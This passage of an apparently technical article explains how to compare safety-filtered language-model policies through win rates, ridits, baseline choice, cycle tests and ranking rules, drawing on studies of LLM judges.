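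These figures are not directly comparable with a win rate of 49.4%, but they can be roughly converted into win rates. If a blocked answer always loses to the answer the user would otherwise have received, each added refusal turns an even comparison into a loss. The win rate then falls by half the increase in the refusal rate, so an increase of 0.38 percentage points lowers it by 0.19 points. On this assumption, a filter could raise the refusal rate by up to four points and still meet the 48% standard.

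Redwood Research's filters rejected about 25% of outputs. If the system had shown readers nothing in those cases, its win rate would have been about 37.5%. Redrawing raised the win rate to more than 49%, but it took more computing. The filters rejected 50–60% of the outputs the generator proposed during redrawing, so the system needed an average of about 2 to 2.5 draws for each sentence it returned.

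Refusal rates and win rates can each understate how much a filter degrades a policy. Redwood Research's filters failed to return a sentence on only 0.06% to 0.26% of prompts, but that count misses any loss of quality in the sentences they did return. A win rate can make refusals look negligible. A loss of 0.19 points can reflect an added refusal rate of 0.38%, which would leave 3,800 requests unanswered each day at a service that receives a million harmless ones.

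A team whose filter draws a new output after rejecting one should report the filtered policy's win rate together with the rejection rate and the share of prompts that receive no output.

### Why a fixed baseline rules out a cycle

All the win rates in the 5,000-prompt check have the unfiltered policy as their *baseline*, the one policy against which a team compares every candidate. Each candidate X then gets a single score,

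S(X) = W(X, baseline).

Each candidate's score against the baseline is a number, so ranking candidates by score is transitive. This holds even if raters disagree or individual raters have cyclic preferences, provided the team uses the same mix of prompts and raters for every candidate.

Filtered policies can beat each other in a cycle even when they are all measured against the same baseline. The three filters in the earlier example, which accept outputs {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7} of a nine-output generator, each beat the next 5/9 of the time, and the third beats the first at the same rate. But all three score exactly 50% against the unfiltered policy, so the comparison with the baseline doesn't show the cycle.

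The score can't form a cycle because, like average quality, it averages a fixed number for each output. Ziegler and colleagues define an output's quality as how often a rater prefers it to a random output of the unfiltered policy on the same prompt. A policy's win rate against the unfiltered policy is therefore the average quality of its outputs. In a head-to-head comparison, an output's value depends on the other policy. Output 4, for example, wins more often against a policy that often writes 2 than against one that often writes 5.

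If every rater shares a single scale of quality, the number is the output's relative rank among the baseline's outputs. Statisticians have used this kind of score since 1958, when Irwin Bross introduced *ridit analysis* to compare groups on scales such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe", where the order is clear but the distances between categories are not.

A ridit gives each category a position between 0 and 1 relative to a reference group. Richard (2020), in *Why Ridits?*, gives the formula:

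ridit of a category = share of the reference group in lower categories + ½ · share in the same category.

One of Bross's examples was a set of 179 injuries from car accidents. The ridits below follow from the counts.

| Injury | Number in reference group | Ridit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.047 |
| Minor | 54 | 0.246 |
| Moderate | 60 | 0.564 |
| Severe | 19 | 0.785 |
| Serious | 9 | 0.863 |
| Critical | 6 | 0.905 |
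| Fatal | 14 | 0.961 |

Of the 179 people, 60 had moderate injuries and 71 were less badly hurt, so the ridit for a moderate injury is (71 + 60/2)/179, or 0.564.

To compare another group with the reference group, an analyst averages the ridits of the other group's members. Suppose that of ten people in cars with a new safety feature, four are unhurt, four have minor injuries and two have moderate ones. Their mean ridit is about 0.23. *Ridit Analysis and Its Use* explains that a group's mean ridit is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random member of the reference group. Higher scores here mean worse injuries, so a random person from the new group is more badly hurt than one from the reference group about 23% of the time, with ties counted as half.

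The mean ridit is calculated the same way as a win rate. In *The ROC Area Under the Curve or Mean Ridit as an Effect-Size*, Smithson relates it to the Mann–Whitney U statistic, a standard way to compare two samples by the order of their values. U counts the pairs, with one value from each sample, in which the first sample's value is larger. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives the mean ridit.

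For filtered policies, the unfiltered policy's outputs are the reference group. With nine equally likely outputs ranked from 1 to 9, the output with rank k has a ridit of (k − ½)/9. Output 4 has a ridit of 3.5/9, or 38.9%, which is the win rate found earlier for a filter that accepts only output 4. The filter that accepts outputs 2, 4 and 9 has a mean ridit of (1.5/9 + 3.5/9 + 8.5/9)/3, or 50%.

Ridits provide numbers for quality without raters having to score anything, but a ridit measures only an output's position among the baseline's outputs. If the baseline often writes middling outputs and rarely writes excellent ones, a small improvement in the middle raises a ridit more than a large improvement near the top. The same outputs would have different ridits with a different baseline.

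## Comparing several candidates through one baseline

If a team ranks several filters by their win rates against the unfiltered policy, the ranking can hide or reverse readers' preferences between them. The three filters modelled on dice each win 50% of the time against the unfiltered policy, although each beats one of the others 5/9 of the time. A tie like this at least gives the team a reason to look further. But one candidate can also score clearly higher than another against the baseline even though readers would prefer the other if they compared the two directly.

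### A ranking that depends on the baseline

Suppose again that a generator has nine equally likely outputs, ranked from 1 to 9 by one consistent rater. An uneven filter accepts outputs 3, 4 and 9, and a steady filter accepts 4, 5 and 6. Against the unfiltered policy, their mean ridits are

S(uneven) = (2.5 + 3.5 + 8.5)/27 ≈ 53.7%
S(steady) = (3.5 + 4.5 + 5.5)/27 = 50%.

Head-to-head, the steady filter wins five of the nine equally likely pairs, ties one and loses three. Counting the tie as half a win, its win rate is 61.1%, even though the uneven filter looks better against the baseline.

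The scores are misleading because of output 9. Its score against the unfiltered policy includes wins over outputs 7 and 8, which the steady filter never accepts. In a direct comparison with the steady filter, output 9 does no better than output 7 would, because both beat every output that filter accepts.

Changing the baseline can reverse the order of the candidates. The simplest baselines always produce the same output, so a candidate's score is how often its output beats that one, counting each tie as half a win.

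| Baseline | Uneven filter {3, 4, 9} | Steady filter {4, 5, 6} |
|---|---|---|
| Always output 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Always output 4 | 50% | 83.3% |
| Always output 5 | 33.3% | 50% |
| Always output 7 | 33.3% | 0% |
| Unfiltered policy | 53.7% | 50% |

Every other baseline is a mixture of fixed outputs like these, and a candidate's score against it is the average of its scores against those outputs, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Choosing a baseline therefore means choosing how much each level of quality counts. Two candidates keep the same order against every baseline only if one does at least as well as the other against every fixed output, and neither of these filters does.

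Comparing candidates through a baseline can reverse their order even when there is no cycle or tie. A filter that accepts outputs 4, 5 and 8 scores 57.4% against the unfiltered policy, and one that accepts 1, 6 and 9 scores 53.7%, but the second filter beats the first in 55.6% of direct comparisons. Both filters beat the unfiltered policy, so the three policies have a transitive order, yet the baseline scores rank the top two in the wrong order.

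Two candidates can also get the same score against a baseline when one always beats the other. In the earlier chain of policies A, B and C, where each version matched the one before, A and C both score 50% against the baseline B, yet A beats C every time.

Scores against the baseline show which of two candidates is better only if the gap between them is very large. With one consistent rater and one prompt, the limits given earlier for two successive wins guarantee that a candidate scoring 71% is at least about level with one scoring 29%. Filters that barely change quality will never produce scores that far apart.

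The best policy generally depends on the baseline, but *Preference learning made easy* proves that if the Bradley-Terry model holds for individual outputs, one policy has the highest possible win rate against every baseline. This result is reassuring for training, though it doesn't help much with ranking real candidates. In the nine-output example, always writing output 9 is the best policy whatever the baseline, but the order of the uneven and steady filters still depends on the baseline.

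### How far apart two filters can be

These examples use filters that reject two thirds of outputs. Lighter filters can't differ as much, because they usually accept the generator's first draw.

Suppose that one filter rejects a share r₁ of the outputs for a prompt and another rejects r₂. Draw one output from the generator for each side. Before any filtering, each side wins half the time, because both outputs come from the same distribution. The first filter changes its side's output only if it rejects the draw, which has probability r₁, and the other filter changes its side's output with probability r₂. The verdict can therefore change in at most a share r₁ + r₂ of comparisons, and no change is worth more than one win:

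|W(filter 1, filter 2) − ½| ≤ r₁ + r₂.

The bound also holds for a whole set of prompts, with the rejection rates averaged over the set. The rater doesn't have to be consistent, as long as the order of the two texts makes no difference on average. But each filtered policy has to return a random accepted output, so the bound fails for a system that draws ten outputs and returns the safest.

The bound can be tightened by looking at the outputs that both filters accept. Let m be their share of the generator's outputs for the prompt. Both policies draw from this shared set with probability m²/((1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)), and each then wins half the time. Even if one policy won every other comparison,

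|W(filter 1, filter 2) − ½| ≤ ½ · [1 − m² / ((1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))].

The shared set is smallest when the filters reject entirely different outputs, so m = 1 − r₁ − r₂. The last column of the table is calculated for this worst case.

| Rejection rates | Simple bound, r₁ + r₂ | Largest possible distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | 2 points | 1.0 point |
| 4% and 4% | 8 points | 4.1 points |
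| 10% and 10% | 20 points | 10.5 points |
| 1% and 25% | 26 points | 13.1 points |
| 25% and 25% | 50 points | 27.8 points |

If every filter rejects 1% of outputs on each prompt, the head-to-head win rate between any two filters must be within about one percentage point of 50%. Any cycle among such filters is too weak to matter for average quality, so the team can choose between them on other grounds.

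For filters that reject as much as Redwood Research's, which rejected about 25% of random outputs, the simple bound allows any head-to-head win rate, and the tighter one allows 22% to 78%. The real win rates were probably much closer to 50%, because the four classifiers shared much of their training data and probably rejected many of the same sentences. A team can measure this overlap without raters by running both classifiers on the same outputs. If each filter accepts 75% of the outputs for a prompt and 70% pass both, the win rate is within 6.4 points of 50%.

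If two policies filter the same baseline with one classifier at different thresholds, the outputs they keep overlap as much as their rejection rates allow. With rejection rates of 25% and 20%, the win rate between the two policies is therefore within 3.1 points of 50%.

The overlap also reduces the number of verdicts a head-to-head comparison needs from raters. Whenever both filters would accept both outputs, the team can record half a win without asking a rater, just as it does for interchangeable outputs when comparing a filter with the unfiltered policy. If each filter accepts 75% of outputs on every prompt, and 70% are accepted by both, raters need to judge only about 13% of pairs. On 5,000 prompts, that is roughly 650 verdicts for a 95% interval of about ±0.5 points. Subtracting two separate baseline scores takes about 2,500 verdicts for an interval of about ±1 point, and the result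 may still have the wrong sign.

A team that has already collected verdicts on pairs of unfiltered outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues did to simulate thresholds, may not need to collect more. If one filter accepts the first output of a pair and another filter accepts the second, the verdict is a comparison between random outputs of the two filtered policies.

### What happened when researchers changed the baseline

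People who rank chatbots face the same problem on a larger scale, and they often use LLM judges because human verdicts are expensive. AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 instructions, has a language model compare each chatbot's answers with those of one baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of baseline affects the ranking. They compared every pair of 20 models that had stored answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the main judge and also tried the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on selected groups of three models.

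The judge gave a probability that one answer was better than the other. To reduce the effect of answer order, Xu and colleagues asked the judge about each pair twice in each order and averaged the results. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. The three comparisons for an instruction violated transitivity about 4 to 8% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and 21 to 23% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

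Most of these violations involved ties rather than cycles. For example, A might tie with B and B with C, while A beats C. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the tie band. Exact ties were very rare, so nearly all the remaining violations must have been cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
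|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A well ahead, B and C close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A and B close, C well behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

True cycles therefore appeared for at most about 3% of instructions, compared with 25% for a judge that picks at random. With GPT-4-Turbo, they were most common when the three models were close in quality, which is also when cycles are most likely among random dice.

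*TrustJudge* (2025) also traced most of the transitivity violations it found to tied verdicts. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), LLM judges compared texts that people had already rated, and the most common violation was two ties followed by a clear preference. That pattern can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. Judges that violated transitivity more often also changed their verdicts more when the answers swapped places, with a correlation of 0.928.

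A low rate of cycles doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly transitive. For over 96% of instructions, answer order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences, and its averaged verdicts clustered near 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers, decided many of the rest.

Answer order also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. Among the three close models, order changed none of the three preferences for 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of those 217 showed a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own reasoning is a second cause, because some violations remain when order has no effect, but a single instruction is weak evidence for that. When they asked the judge to explain its reasoning before answering, order affected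 its preferences less, but violations rose from 68 to 153.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of the 20 models. One appeared when they kept only one verdict per pair and instruction, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. In their overall ranking, these three models are within 12 points of each other on the chess-style Elo scale, which corresponds to win rates between 50% and 52%. They repeated the random-order test 50 times and found that win rates fitted the Bradley-Terry model less well than with balanced order. They didn't report how often the cycle recurred, so it may have been chance.

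The rankings still changed with the baseline. Using each of the 20 models as the baseline gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models had the same place in all of them. On average, 61% of models kept their place between any two rankings. These figures count every change of place, so if four pairs of neighbours swap, eight models move and only 60% keep their place, which is close to the average. The rankings therefore seem unreliable for models that are close together, but the figures don't show that a baseline often puts a poor model above a good one.

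Xu and colleagues also describe a "soft" kind of non-transitivity. GPT-4-Turbo scored 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual figure was 72%. The Bradley-Terry formula fails here, but transitivity holds, because GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o are level with each other and both beat Claude 3 Opus. Such prediction errors can still change a ranking when two models have almost the same score.

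All these verdicts came from LLM judges, and both judges in the main study are now several model generations old, so the rates of cycles and ties are weak evidence of how often human contractors would produce them. The warning about baselines applies to people too, because the order of the uneven and steady filters reversed even with a single, perfectly consistent rater.

### Choosing a baseline

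Xu and colleagues recommend a tournament among all the models instead. Others have looked for better ways to use a single baseline, which is still common. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for evaluations with LLM judges, supports four benchmarks with fixed baselines.

Comparing 18 systems in every possible pair takes 153 matchups, while comparing them with a baseline takes only one per system and loses little accuracy when the judge is strong. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 18 systems and checked the resulting rankings against Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers. With GPT-4o as the judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.944 for all pairs and 0.953 for a GPT-4 baseline. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge,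 it was 0.934 for all pairs and 0.899 for the baseline.

Gao and colleagues found that agreement with people fell sharply among systems of similar quality. In one case it fell by 25 points for systems whose Arena ratings were within about 40 rating points of each other. A 40-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 56% for the higher-rated system. Two filters that each reject 4% of the outputs on every prompt are always closer in quality than that, because neither can beat the other more than 54.1% of the time. Agreement also fell among similar systems when every pair was compared directly, so using a baseline is not the only cause.

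The choice of baseline also matters. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They used each model in turn as the baseline and checked, for each judge, how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs.

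Models in the middle of the ranking made the best baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the reported correlation for Gemma 3 27B means that using it as the baseline put only five of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full comparison. The number was 21 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, and 20 for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. The evidence against very strong baselines is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones, since o3 was the worst choice for all five judges, while Maverick was better than average for two. However, a smaller test on AlpacaEval supports the case against weak baselines. Using Falcon 40B, a much older model, put 11 of 55 pairs in a different order, compared with one for the best baselines.

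A very strong or very weak baseline separates candidates poorly because nearly all of them get the same result against it. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those verdicts can't show which of the others was better. If a share p of the candidates beats the baseline on a typical prompt, with no ties, two random candidates get different results on about 2p(1 − p) of prompts. That is 50% when the baseline beats half the candidates and 18% when it beats nine in ten.

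The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons are needed to separate two close candidates. When both score about p against the baseline, the gap between their scores shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), while the random error shrinks only with the square root of p(1 − p). The number of comparisons needed is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)).

| Candidates' score against the baseline | Comparisons needed, relative to a score of 50% |
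|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% or 20% | 1.6 times as many |
| 90% or 10% | 2.8 times as many |
| 98% or 2% | 12.8 times as many |

Even with a good baseline, many verdicts don't help tell two models apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted clear and slight wins as different verdicts, but two models still got the same verdict on an average of 39% of prompts with the best baseline and 55% with o3. When one model does better on 55% of the prompts that distinguish the two, they estimated that telling them apart takes about 1,010 prompts with the best baseline and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. Using the strength of each verdict reduced the number of prompts needed with a typical baseline from 1,143 to 930.

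These results measure agreement with the same judge's full comparison, which can itself be wrong. DeepSeek-V3's full ranking had a correlation of only 0.495 with the human ranking. A well-chosen baseline makes the evaluation more efficient, but it can't correct a judge whose preferences differ from readers'.

A baseline may also stop being suitable as the candidates improve. JudgeArena's stored baselines include a GPT-4 model from November 2023, which most current models would probably beat on nearly every prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise choosing a baseline close in quality to the candidates and testing it on a few prompts first. In their data, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines. For only three candidates, they recommend comparing all three pairs, which takes no more verdicts than comparing each candidate with an outside baseline.

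For filtered policies, the unfiltered policy is usually a good baseline by this standard, since candidates that preserve quality score close to 50% against it. A much stronger chatbot would be a poor baseline because it would beat nearly everything the filtered policies write.

### Matching the baseline to the question

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also advise researchers to use a natural baseline when there is one, and to draw no conclusions about other pairs. In their example, researchers compare a new training method with a similar existing one, using the new model as the baseline. For a filter, the natural baseline is the unfiltered policy. Each candidate's score shows whether that filter makes the text worse, so a team can test ten filters without comparing them with each other. The baseline has to stay the same, because replacing it with each new version brings back the gradual losses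 described earlier.

Often a team doesn't need to know which filter produces the best text. Redwood Research, for example, wanted as few injuries as possible without a noticeable loss of quality. A team with that aim can discard every filter that scores too low on quality against the unfiltered policy, then choose the remaining one that lets through the fewest injuries, without ranking the remaining filters by quality.

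If the team wants to know which of two filters readers prefer, it should first work out the largest possible difference between them from their rejection rates and the outputs they both accept. If that difference is too small to matter, either filter will do. Otherwise, the team should compare the filters head to head, even if their baseline scores are clearly different.

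## Testing for a cycle and ranking candidates when there is one

A team that compares three filters head to head may find a cycle that isn't real. Suppose the filters are equally good, each pair gets its own set of comparisons, and no pair ties. Each of the three majorities is then a coin toss, so there are eight equally likely patterns. Six of them rank the filters in a clear order and two are cycles, so a quarter of such tests show a cycle by chance. Collecting more comparisons brings the win rates in a false cycle closer to one half, but it doesn't make false cycles less frequent.

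False alarms become more common with more candidates. If k candidates are equally good, the chance that their majorities contain no cycle is k!/2^(k(k−1)/2).

| Equally good candidates | Chance of at least one apparent cycle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 88.3% |
| 6 | 97.8% |

### Testing every link

To find out whether a single win rate differs from one half, a team needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ¼ / d²

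comparisons, where d is the true distance from one half. This gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power at the 5% level. The three filters modelled on dice beat each other 5/9 of the time, so telling that rate from one half takes about 635 comparisons per pair. At the limit of 0.618 for independent draws, about 140 are enough, but telling 51% from 50% takes about 19,600.

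A cycle requires all three win rates to be above one half. The team can test each win rate separately, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and report a cycle only if all three pass. This needs no correction for running three tests, because if there is no cycle, at least one true win rate is at or below one half, and that one passes at most 5% of the time.

This test misses a real cycle if even one link fails by chance. With 635 comparisons per pair, each link of the dice cycle passes about 88% of the time, but all three pass only about 68% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 780 comparisons per pair, or 2,350 in total. If each link has a win rate of only 51%, reaching 80% takes about 24,000 comparisons per pair. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that there is no cycle, especially among filters that barely change quality.

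A false cycle can easily appear in a table of win rates. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) trained 14 policies to summarise text and had an LLM judge compare every pair 2,000 times. One policy beat a second in 51.0% of comparisons, the second beat a third in 51.1%, and the third beat the first in 51.2%. A win rate would need to be about 51.8% to pass the one-sided test, so none of these three passes. The 14 policies form 364 groups of three, so we should expect at least one group to look like a cycle.

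A weaker question, whether a single score per policy can explain the results, takes fewer verdicts to answer. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, fit one score to each item and measure what the differences between scores leave unexplained. They found persistent cyclic patterns among NBA teams. Their main tests use numerical margins, such as the points margin in a basketball game.

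A simple test for a cycle among three policies adds the win rates of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each win rate were one half plus the difference between the two policies' scores, the total would be exactly 1.5. The Bradley-Terry model gives nearly the same total when the policies are close in quality. The dice filters' win rates total 5/3, and about 210 comparisons per pair would detect that excess with 80% power.

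But a total above 1.5 doesn't prove there is a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6, although the order is clear. The test also needs three candidates that have all faced each other. Singh and Davidov prove that it cannot detect anything when the comparisons contain no closed loop, as when every candidate faces only the baseline.

### Counting circular triads

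With many candidates, or many outputs for one prompt, counting cycles is easier than testing them one by one. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the standard count in 1940 to measure how consistent a judge is. They called a group of three items a *circular triad* if the judge's verdicts on them form a cycle.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat D. A, B and C have two wins each and D has none. There are four groups of three. In a group with a clear order, exactly one member beats the other two, and an item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 groups. That comes to 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 groups with a clear order, which leaves one circular triad. For k items,

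circular triads = k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 − sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all items.

The *coefficient of consistency* is one minus the ratio of the number of circular triads to the largest number possible. For k items, that maximum is k(k² − 1)/24 when k is odd and k(k² − 4)/24 when k is even. Four items can have at most two circular triads, so the one here gives a coefficient of 0.5.

A coefficient of 0.5 can be no better than guessing. Someone who guesses makes a quarter of all triads circular on average, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5 with four items, 0.25 with ten, and close to zero with very many. The coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the number of items. Even a perfect score on five items is weak evidence that someone isn't guessing, because a guesser achieves it 12% of the time. With six items, the chance falls to about 2%.

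The count applies only when the judge picks a winner every time. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends it to ties, which allow more kinds of inconsistency. With ties, all four triads among four items can be inconsistent.

A ranking can have a high coefficient and still be unreliable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a judge could make up a random order on each run and answer every comparison to match it. They had three LLMs compare homeless households competing for services and, in a separate task, patients waiting in emergency departments. Llama's verdicts had the highest coefficient within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. They recommend measuring both consistency within a run and stability between runs.

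A low coefficient doesn't always mean that raters were careless, either. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), a study of augmented reality, notes that participants can agree strongly with each other while all making the same circular choices. Raters who were guessing would not agree so strongly, so a team that finds many circular triads should check whether raters agree on the individual pairs.

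### Comparing two filters with old verdicts

A team with old verdicts on pairs of unfiltered outputs can reuse them to compare two filters on the same generator.

Whenever filter X accepts one output of a pair and filter Y accepts the other, the verdict counts as a match between X and Y. If both filters accept both outputs, the pair counts twice, once each way, and gives each filter one win. For each prompt, the estimate is

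estimated W(X, Y) = (wins of X + ½ · ties) / (number of matches),

and the team averages this over prompts.

The table shows six labelled pairs for the nine-output generator, with filters A = {2, 4, 9}, B = {1, 6, 8} and C = {3, 5, 7}. The rater always prefers the higher-ranked output.

| Pair of outputs | Match | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | A against B | B |
| 9 and 1 | A against B | A |
| 8 and 5 | B against C | B |
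| 3 and 4 | C against A | A |
| 7 and 2 | C against A | C |
| 4 and 9 | none, as only A accepts them | – |

In a large sample, two ninths of the pairs would match A against B, and each of the other two matchups would get the same share. The test for a cycle needs 780 matches per matchup, which would take about 3,500 labelled pairs. Testing with new head-to-head comparisons would take only 2,350 verdicts, so the method saves work only if the labels already exist.

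Each labelled pair provides less information for comparing two filters when they accept mostly the same outputs. If each filter accepts 75% of all outputs, and 70% of all outputs pass both, about 725 of 5,000 labelled pairs can favour one filter over the other. The other pairs either give each filter one win or can't be used.

The method fails for very strict filters. On a prompt where each filter accepts a different 10% of outputs, only 2% of pairs give a match, so 22 labelled pairs give fewer than one match on average. The team should collect new comparisons for such prompts, because dropping them would bias the result towards easy ones. Like the earlier shortcuts, reusing comparisons requires each filtered policy to return a random accepted output, so it can't evaluate a new generator trained to imitate a filter.

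Verdicts on the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the result look too precise. The team can estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, with all their pairs, and measuring how much the win rate varies.

### Four ways to rank the candidates

If the cycle is real, the team still has to choose a policy. Xu and colleagues recommended a tournament among all the models instead of a fixed baseline. But a tournament only produces win rates, and there are several rules for turning those into a ranking.

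The simplest way to rank candidates when there is a cycle is to average each candidate's win rate over all its rivals. A second way is to fit Bradley-Terry scores to the whole tournament. A third, *Copeland's rule*, counts how many rivals each candidate beats.

The fourth rule gives a random mixture of candidates instead of a ranking. For each prompt, the system picks one candidate at random, using fixed probabilities, and returns its output. The *von Neumann winner* is a mixture that no candidate beats more than half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists, even when every candidate loses to some other candidate.

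The table applies all four rules to the dice filters and to the earlier example of disagreeing raters, in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 55%. Every pair gets the same number of comparisons.

| Rule | Dice filters A, B, C | Disagreeing raters A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 50%, 50%, 50% | 57.5%, 52.5%, 40% |
| Bradley-Terry score | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.07, −0.27 |
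| Rivals beaten | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Share of the mixture | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 50%, 10%, 40% |

Every rule correctly produces a three-way tie for the dice filters, because their win rates provide no basis for ranking one above another. But the rules give different results for the disagreeing raters.

A filter's average win rate depends on which other filters are in the tournament. Suppose the team adds an exact copy of filter B to the dice tournament. A now beats two of its three rivals, so its average rises to 51.9%, while C's falls to 48.1%. A ranks first because the team entered B, which A beats, twice. This could easily happen in practice, since a team may test several almost identical thresholds of one classifier.

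Ranking by average win rate can also fail to put first a candidate that beats every other. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, A averages 51% and B averages 69.5%. Copeland's rule puts A first because it counts a 51% win the same as a 90% win. Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. A is the safer choice if the team expects a direct comparison with any one rival, but its advantage over B is so small that a few hundred comparisons could easily reverse it.

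Bradley-Terry scores rank candidates in the same order as the average if the team compares every pair equally often. Otherwise, the scores adjust for the strength of each candidate's opponents, which is useful when there is a true order. In a cycle, however, the ranking can depend on which pairs the team compares most often. Suppose the team compares A with B three times as often as it compares the other pairs of dice filters. The fitted scores then put A first, C second and B last, although B beats C and C beats A. If the extra comparisons are between B and C instead, B comes first.

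When three candidates form a cycle, each one's share of the von Neumann mixture is proportional to how far the winner's rate exceeds 50% when the other two are compared. For the disagreeing raters, those margins are 25 points for A, 5 for B and 20 for C, which gives shares of 50%, 10% and 40%. C has the lowest average but gets a large share because it is the only candidate that beats A. The shares can also be very sensitive to errors in the win rates. If C beat A 49% of the time instead of 55%, A would beat both rivals and its share would be 100%.

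Each of the three dice filters accepts three of the nine outputs, with no overlap between filters, and produces each accepted output with probability 1/3. Choosing a filter uniformly at random therefore produces each of the nine outputs with probability 1/9, so the equal mixture is the same as the unfiltered generator.

This mixture would not help a team that built the filters for safety and cares about what they refuse. The share of harmful outputs in a mixture is the average of the candidates' shares, weighted by how often the system uses each one. The mixture never produces an output that every filter refuses, but a rule based on quality alone does not count this in a filter's favor. The team should therefore first discard filters that let through too many harmful outputs.

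*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) ranks AI agents by an equilibrium of this kind, which can differ between contexts. In its tests with intransitive preferences, the method identified the agents in the winning mixture more accurately than averages or Bradley-Terry scores did, and its mixtures were harder for a rival to beat. Both measures improve as a mixture gets closer to the equilibrium, so the results are better evidence that the method finds the mixture than that a team should want it.

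### Removing cycles from LLM judges' verdicts

Researchers who use LLM judges often treat a cycle as an error and remove it. One example is PGED, the method Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, which combines several judges and then removes the cycles.

PGED draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, weighted by the number of wins. It adds up the weights from all the judges, then removes arrows with as little total weight as possible so that no cycle remains. Finding the exact minimum takes too long for large graphs, so PGED uses a fast approximation. It then ranks each item by the number of other items reachable from it along the remaining arrows.

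Hu and colleagues first showed how common cycles are. When GPT-4o judged ten answers to each question, its verdicts contained a cycle for 64% of programming questions and 38% of mathematics questions. Both rates are below what guessing would produce, since random verdicts on ten answers almost always contain a cycle. Some of the cycles may also have arisen because the answers were equally good.

In the main test, Qwen2-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, wrote ten answers to each question, and three much smaller models judged them. The table shows the average score of the chosen answers on five benchmarks.

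| How the answer was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small judges | 53.7 |
| Combined graph, cycles left in | 54.9 |
| Combined graph, cycles removed (PGED) | 57.0 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycles left in | 53.1 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycles removed | 55.0 |

Removing cycles added about two points in both cases. When four judges ranked 30 chatbots, it also raised the average correlation with the AlpacaEval ranking from 0.707 to 0.725.

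*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes cycles earlier, from the verdicts used to train a judge. The researchers had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare pairs of answers from 14 chatbots in both orders, and treated a pair as tied if the verdict changed with the order. They then found groups of answers linked by cycles, re-ranked each group by number of wins, and discarded every verdict that conflicted with the new ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. They trained a smaller model on the remaining verdicts and tested it on answers from seven other chatbots.

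The measure of non-transitivity was the share of answers that belonged to a group with a cycle or an inconsistent tie. This share fell from 64.3% for judges trained on all the verdicts to 50.5% for judges trained on the cleaned ones. Removing a random 20% of the verdicts gave results similar to removing none, so the improvement came from which verdicts were removed, not from having fewer of them.

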